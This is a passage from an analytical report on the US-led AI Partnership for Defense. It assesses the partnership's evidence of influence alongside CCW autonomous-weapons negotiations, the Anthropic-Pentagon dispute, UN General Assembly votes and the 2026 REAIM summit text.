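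*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what followed. A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the CCW works by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and the supporters kept weakening their text to win over Russia and the United States. At about 2 a.m. on the last night, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 both were gone, and the conference agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding.

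Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that it could be viewed optimistically or pessimistically. ABC News reports that Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The states have until 2028, so the United States did not get the five years it had proposed, but it did avoid a commitment to a treaty.

Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules, and he blames both powers equally in his headline. The details he gives point more to Russia, at least on the final night. The American role is clearer in September, when diplomats told Le Poidevin that the United States and Russia had both proposed late changes and deletions to the expert group's draft. Washington had also formally asked at least six countries to support its position. One diplomat saw this as a sign that Washington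 was trying to reach a consensus.

Esper had presented Russia as a rival, but the United States and Russia largely agree on the treaty question, and many of America's friends oppose them. The CCW conference also weakens the objection to closed membership, since it included the rivals and the non-aligned states and still produced no limits. Russia can veto limits there because the CCW works by consensus, but a forum that excluded Russia could not restrain it. Campaigners increasingly look to a treaty negotiated outside the CCW, where no single state could block the text, though the major military powers might not join.

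The Partnership is more secretive than the CCW. Although the final CCW drafting took place behind closed doors, Løvold could still report which words were cut and roughly when. Nobody outside the Partnership could write a similar account of any of its meetings.

### What the Anthropic dispute added

The AI company Anthropic would not allow the US military to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon rejected those conditions on 27 February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) called the rejection "a clear sign" that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

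American forces were already using Anthropic's Claude model, which helped them assess intelligence and plan strikes in Iran, according to press reports cited in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Anthropic thought the technology for autonomous weapons was not ready but did not oppose them in principle, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they "may prove critical for our national defense".

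Human Rights Watch's conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. A defence ministry can refuse to let a supplier set its rules and still keep rules of its own, and the Pentagon had never promised to do without autonomous weapons. But the dispute, which did not involve the Partnership, supports Klare's warning about voluntary restraint. Once the Pentagon rejected the company's conditions, the remaining safeguards were existing law and the department's own policy, which it can rewrite.

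### Can a discussion forum be blamed for not making law?

The Partnership generally can't negotiate binding limits, because foreign ministries usually lead treaty negotiations and its members are defence institutions with no mandate to negotiate. Member countries can discuss data quality in the Partnership and still vote for a treaty elsewhere. To show that the forum displaces a treaty, a critic would need evidence that a government had cited it as a reason not to negotiate, and no such case is known. By contrast, the non-binding instrument that the United States proposed in 2026 was openly an alternative to treaty negotiations.

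There are two reasons not to dismiss the objection entirely. First, Esper credited the Partnership with shaping norms, so it is fair to ask what those norms are and whether they restrain anyone. Second, the United States' 2024 submission and 2026 working paper both cite what armed forces already do, which lawyers call "state practice", as evidence that autonomous weapons are compatible with existing rules. If 16 armed forces learn from one another how to adopt AI, their practice may become more alike, and governments could later cite it in the same way. The effect is probably small, since the forum's known topics are mostly far removed from the use of weapons, but outsiders cannot check this without minutes.

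## What influence can be shown?

There is good evidence that the members met and shared experience, but no public evidence that they built anything together or that the Partnership changed any country's policy. The Partnership may still have had some influence, because an official could hear a useful idea at a closed meeting and try it in their own country without leaving a public trace.

Evidence of influence can be sorted into four levels:

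- *Meetings held*: officials from the member countries came together and talked.
- *Products made*: the members produced something they could use, such as a shared dataset, a joint test or an agreed glossary.
- *Changes in members' policy or practice*: a defence ministry does something differently because of the forum.
- *Effects on international norms or rivals*: countries outside the forum, above all China and Russia, change their rules or behaviour because of it.

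These don't have to happen in order. A ministry could improve its training after one good talk, without any joint product. But a change in policy counts as influence only if the forum helped cause it, which is hard to establish because the countries also talk to each other in many other places.

### Promises and results

The eleven meetings establish the first level of influence, but the founders had promised more. The original goals, which Stanley-Lockman quotes, included "potential frameworks and new tools for international data sharing, cooperative development" and better interoperability. The founders also expected more countries to join.

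Three more countries joined in May 2021, within the year the JAIC had allowed, but no others are known to have joined since. The CDAO counted 16 members in April 2024 and again in 2025. The JAIC had approached many friendly countries at the start, so there were probably enough candidates, but it is unknown whether any of them applied.

The tools are a different matter. On the timetable that Stephanie Culberson gave in early 2021, the members would have had a way to assess their readiness by early 2023, and could have a joint tool for pooling data by now. Neither is publicly known. (The word "potential" gives the Pentagon some cover, since it had promised to explore these things rather than to deliver them.)

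The closest thing to an assessment of the Partnership's influence is a table at the end of Stanley-Lockman's 2021 paper, which sets out what each of the Pentagon's international arrangements could contribute to military AI in five areas. She expected the Partnership's members to unite around democratic ethics and governance for military AI and around their shared difficulties in adopting it. She marked joint research and joint testing "too early to assess". She found no specific mechanism for exchanging staff, although the JAIC had once hosted a foreign exchange officer. She listed data sharing only as a possible topic for future meetings.

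That verdict was fair after three meetings, but it is no longer too early to judge. Public accounts of later meetings describe talks, panel discussions and tabletop exercises, but no joint research project or joint test of a system. Unless such work has been kept secret, the entry for both areas should now be "none".

The example of the Five Eyes makes secrecy a less convincing explanation. This intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States has more reason than most groups to keep its work secret, yet Stanley-Lockman could describe some of its joint work on autonomous systems in detail. In November 2018, Australia hosted an exercise with 450 people from the five countries. More than 100 engineers worked on and tested Allied Impact, command software with components from four of the five. The software is meant to let a single operator control 17 different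 uncrewed vehicles. If the Partnership had produced anything on this scale, some of it would probably have become public.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the Five Eyes countries trust each other more than most allies do and already had agreements for sharing sensitive data. But it also suggests that the Partnership may have produced so little because four of its members, including the United States, already had a better forum for building things together.

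Official praise for the forum does not supply the missing evidence of influence. Radha Plumb, who headed the CDAO in 2024, opened the tenth meeting by calling it "a practical partnership to make real the transformational promise of AI". In support, the CDAO listed responsible AI, data readiness, command and control, and human capital as subjects on which members share expertise. That is evidence that members discuss these subjects, but not that the discussions have produced anything. To show a practical result, the CDAO would have to name a project that a member improved, or a mistake it avoided, because of something another member told it.

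### Did any member change its policy or practice?

The Pentagon is also a member and could, in theory, learn as much from the forum as anyone else. Writing in The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* in 2022, Casey Mahoney doubted that the Pentagon was set up to do so. Mahoney did credit the Partnership with growing and with moving from general conversation to discussing scenarios for using AI. Mahoney saw this as progress towards a recommendation by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a bipartisan American body, that the Pentagon work on specific uses of AI in exercises and wargames.

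But the Pentagon's work with partners was usually tied to a single country, armed service or purchasing programme. Mahoney feared that the lessons would be "lost and forgotten in the massive Pentagon bureaucracy". The proposed first step was simply to identify when the department's offices dealt with partners in ways that should inform how it builds, tests and fields AI. Because the department had not yet done this, it had no reliable way of using what it learned.

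Mahoney also wanted the CDAO, which was then being set up, to work with partners on a technical glossary for AI. A glossary would have been a natural product for the Partnership, which had already met five times, but Mahoney did not say whether the members had tried to write one. The criticism gives a reason to doubt that a good discussion automatically led to a better American system, but it is now more than four years old and was about the Pentagon as a whole, so it doesn't prove that the CDAO failed to use what it heard.

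The obvious place to look for influence on the other members is their published defence AI strategies. To show influence rather than just participation, a strategy would have to link something specific, such as a new testing rule or training course, to the Partnership, not only list it among the groups the country belongs to. It is an open question whether any member's strategy does this.

Similar wording in two members' AI policies would not be enough to show that the Partnership influenced them. If Norway and Canada both promise "traceable" or "governable" AI, they may have taken the idea from the Partnership, but they could also have taken it from the Pentagon, which published its principles before the forum existed, or from NATO, which adopted its own AI strategy in October 2021. The National Interest describes NATO's strategy as mostly about responsible use. Nine of the Partnership's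 16 members were in NATO at the time, and eleven are now.

The CDAO has adapted the Pentagon's responsible-AI toolkit with NATO, for example, but it is hard to show whether the Partnership contributed. Although the Partnership spent its tenth meeting on putting responsible AI into practice, which is the toolkit's purpose, the United States belongs to NATO and could have taken the toolkit there directly.

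If Norway's defence ministry started using a checklist from the toolkit, its staff might have heard about it at a Partnership meeting, read the published American version, received the adapted one through NATO, or asked a contact at the Pentagon. To credit the Partnership, an outsider would need a document or an official's account that names the meeting. Without either, it would help if Norway had adopted the checklist soon after a meeting and before NATO offered it.

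Members outside NATO make a better test, because NATO can be ruled out as the source of their policies. If Japan, Singapore and South Korea all adopted something like the toolkit while similar countries outside the Partnership did not, the forum would become a plausible cause. Even then, separate agreements could complicate the comparison. Singapore's defence science agency, for example, had its own agreement with the JAIC, according to Stanley-Lockman.

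### What do votes and endorsements show?

Governments' public positions on military AI are easier to check than their internal practices, but they are a weak test of the Partnership's influence. The JAIC chose countries that were already friendly and keen, so if all 16 vote the same way, they may have agreed from the start.

More than 50 countries joined the Political Declaration. Even if every Partnership member did, at least 35 of those countries were outside the Partnership. Evidently a government did not need to attend the forum to accept American ideas about responsible military AI.

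Disagreement is more informative because it shows that membership does not bind a government to the American position, and it puts an upper limit on how much the forum can have aligned its members. But it doesn't show that the forum failed at its everyday work, since a defence ministry can learn a lot about data from an ally whose diplomats vote the other way.

The table compares the members' positions on the final text of the 2026 REAIM summit and on two UN General Assembly resolutions about autonomous weapons. The REAIM column follows the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The 2024 votes are from the roll call for *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024). For 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (United Nations) lists only the countries that voted against or abstained,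 so the other members voted in favour or were absent.

| Country | REAIM text, 2026 | Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | Autonomous weapons, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden, United Kingdom | Endorsed | For | For or absent |
| Estonia | Not on the list | Abstained | For or absent |
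| Israel | Not on the list | Abstained | Against |
| United States | Not on the list | For | Against |
| *For comparison:* China | Not on the list | Abstained | Abstained |
| *For comparison:* Russia | Not on the list | Against | Against |

Thirteen of America's fifteen partners in the AI Partnership for Defense endorsed a REAIM text that the United States had declined. The split is wider than it appeared at the summit, where 35 countries signed, and Spain's list of endorsers has since grown to 45.

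The UN votes show a similar split. In 2024, the United States and thirteen of its partners voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons. A year later, the United States and Israel voted against, but the other fourteen members did not. Israel had abstained in 2024, so it may have been following Washington.

The United States also voted against a broader resolution on AI in the military domain in 2025, after voting in favour in 2024. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reports the American explanation that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over a critical technology. The text was mild, arranging informal talks in Geneva, and the Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5. Israel was again the only other Partnership member to vote against.

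The simplest explanation for the American change is the new administration. If the forum had given Washington much influence over its partners' diplomacy, more of them might have followed. It is equally possible that nobody raised these votes at a Partnership meeting.

Estonia is an exception, having abstained on autonomous weapons in 2024, as did Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Romania, none of which belongs to the Partnership. All of these countries except Poland stopped abstaining in 2025. Estonia is also missing from the REAIM list, as are Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. Estonia has acted more like its neighbours than like its fellow members, perhaps because countries close to Russia have similar worries about limits on weapons.

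Within NATO, Partnership members can be roughly compared with similar countries outside the Partnership. Ten NATO countries other than the United States belong to the Partnership, and nine of them endorsed the REAIM text. Of the 21 NATO countries outside the Partnership, 15 endorsed it. Partnership members were somewhat more likely to endorse the text, but a few countries account for the difference.

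In another vote in 2025, the General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France, Israel and the United States were the only members of the Partnership to vote against. They are also the only members with nuclear weapons, although Israel has never confirmed that it has them, so the split had nothing to do with the forum.

The latest vote does not yet add much evidence of influence, because no country-by-country breakdown was found. The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 with 152 votes in favour, according to the UN record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Support rose to 166 in 2024 and was 164 in 2025. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a fourth resolution with 163 states in favour, Stop Killer Robots reports. American policy had not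 softened by the following month, when opposition from the United States and Russia helped weaken the agreement in Geneva, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA.

### Norms and rivals

The best argument for a wider effect is the content of the REAIM text. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. Much of this resembles the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The endorsing countries also agreed that it was time to put principles into practice ("operationalization") and wanted to share knowledge to help each other develop policies and guidelines (REAIM (2026)). The Partnership has been trying to do this for its own members since 2020.

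A supporter could argue that the Partnership helped to make these ideas normal among America's allies, so that they survived when Washington lost interest. Thirteen of the 45 countries that endorsed the text had been in the Partnership, which is consistent with this, but the other 32, including Chile, Kenya and Pakistan, never were. The text also builds on the documents of the 2023 and 2024 summits, which are a much more direct source. And armed forces commonly require testing and clear chains of command, so several groups could have arrived at these requirements separately.

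Support for the summits' texts has also narrowed. Dawn reports that around 60 countries, including the United States, backed the earlier ones, compared with 45 on the latest Spanish list. If the aim was to build lasting international norms under American leadership, losing the United States matters more than gaining any other signatory.

There is no sign that the forum influenced China or Russia. In UN votes on autonomous weapons in 2024 and 2025, China abstained and Russia voted against both times. China endorsed the first REAIM summit's text in 2023 but not those of 2024 and 2026. It was the United States that changed its position at the UN, voting with Russia in 2025 on all three resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI.
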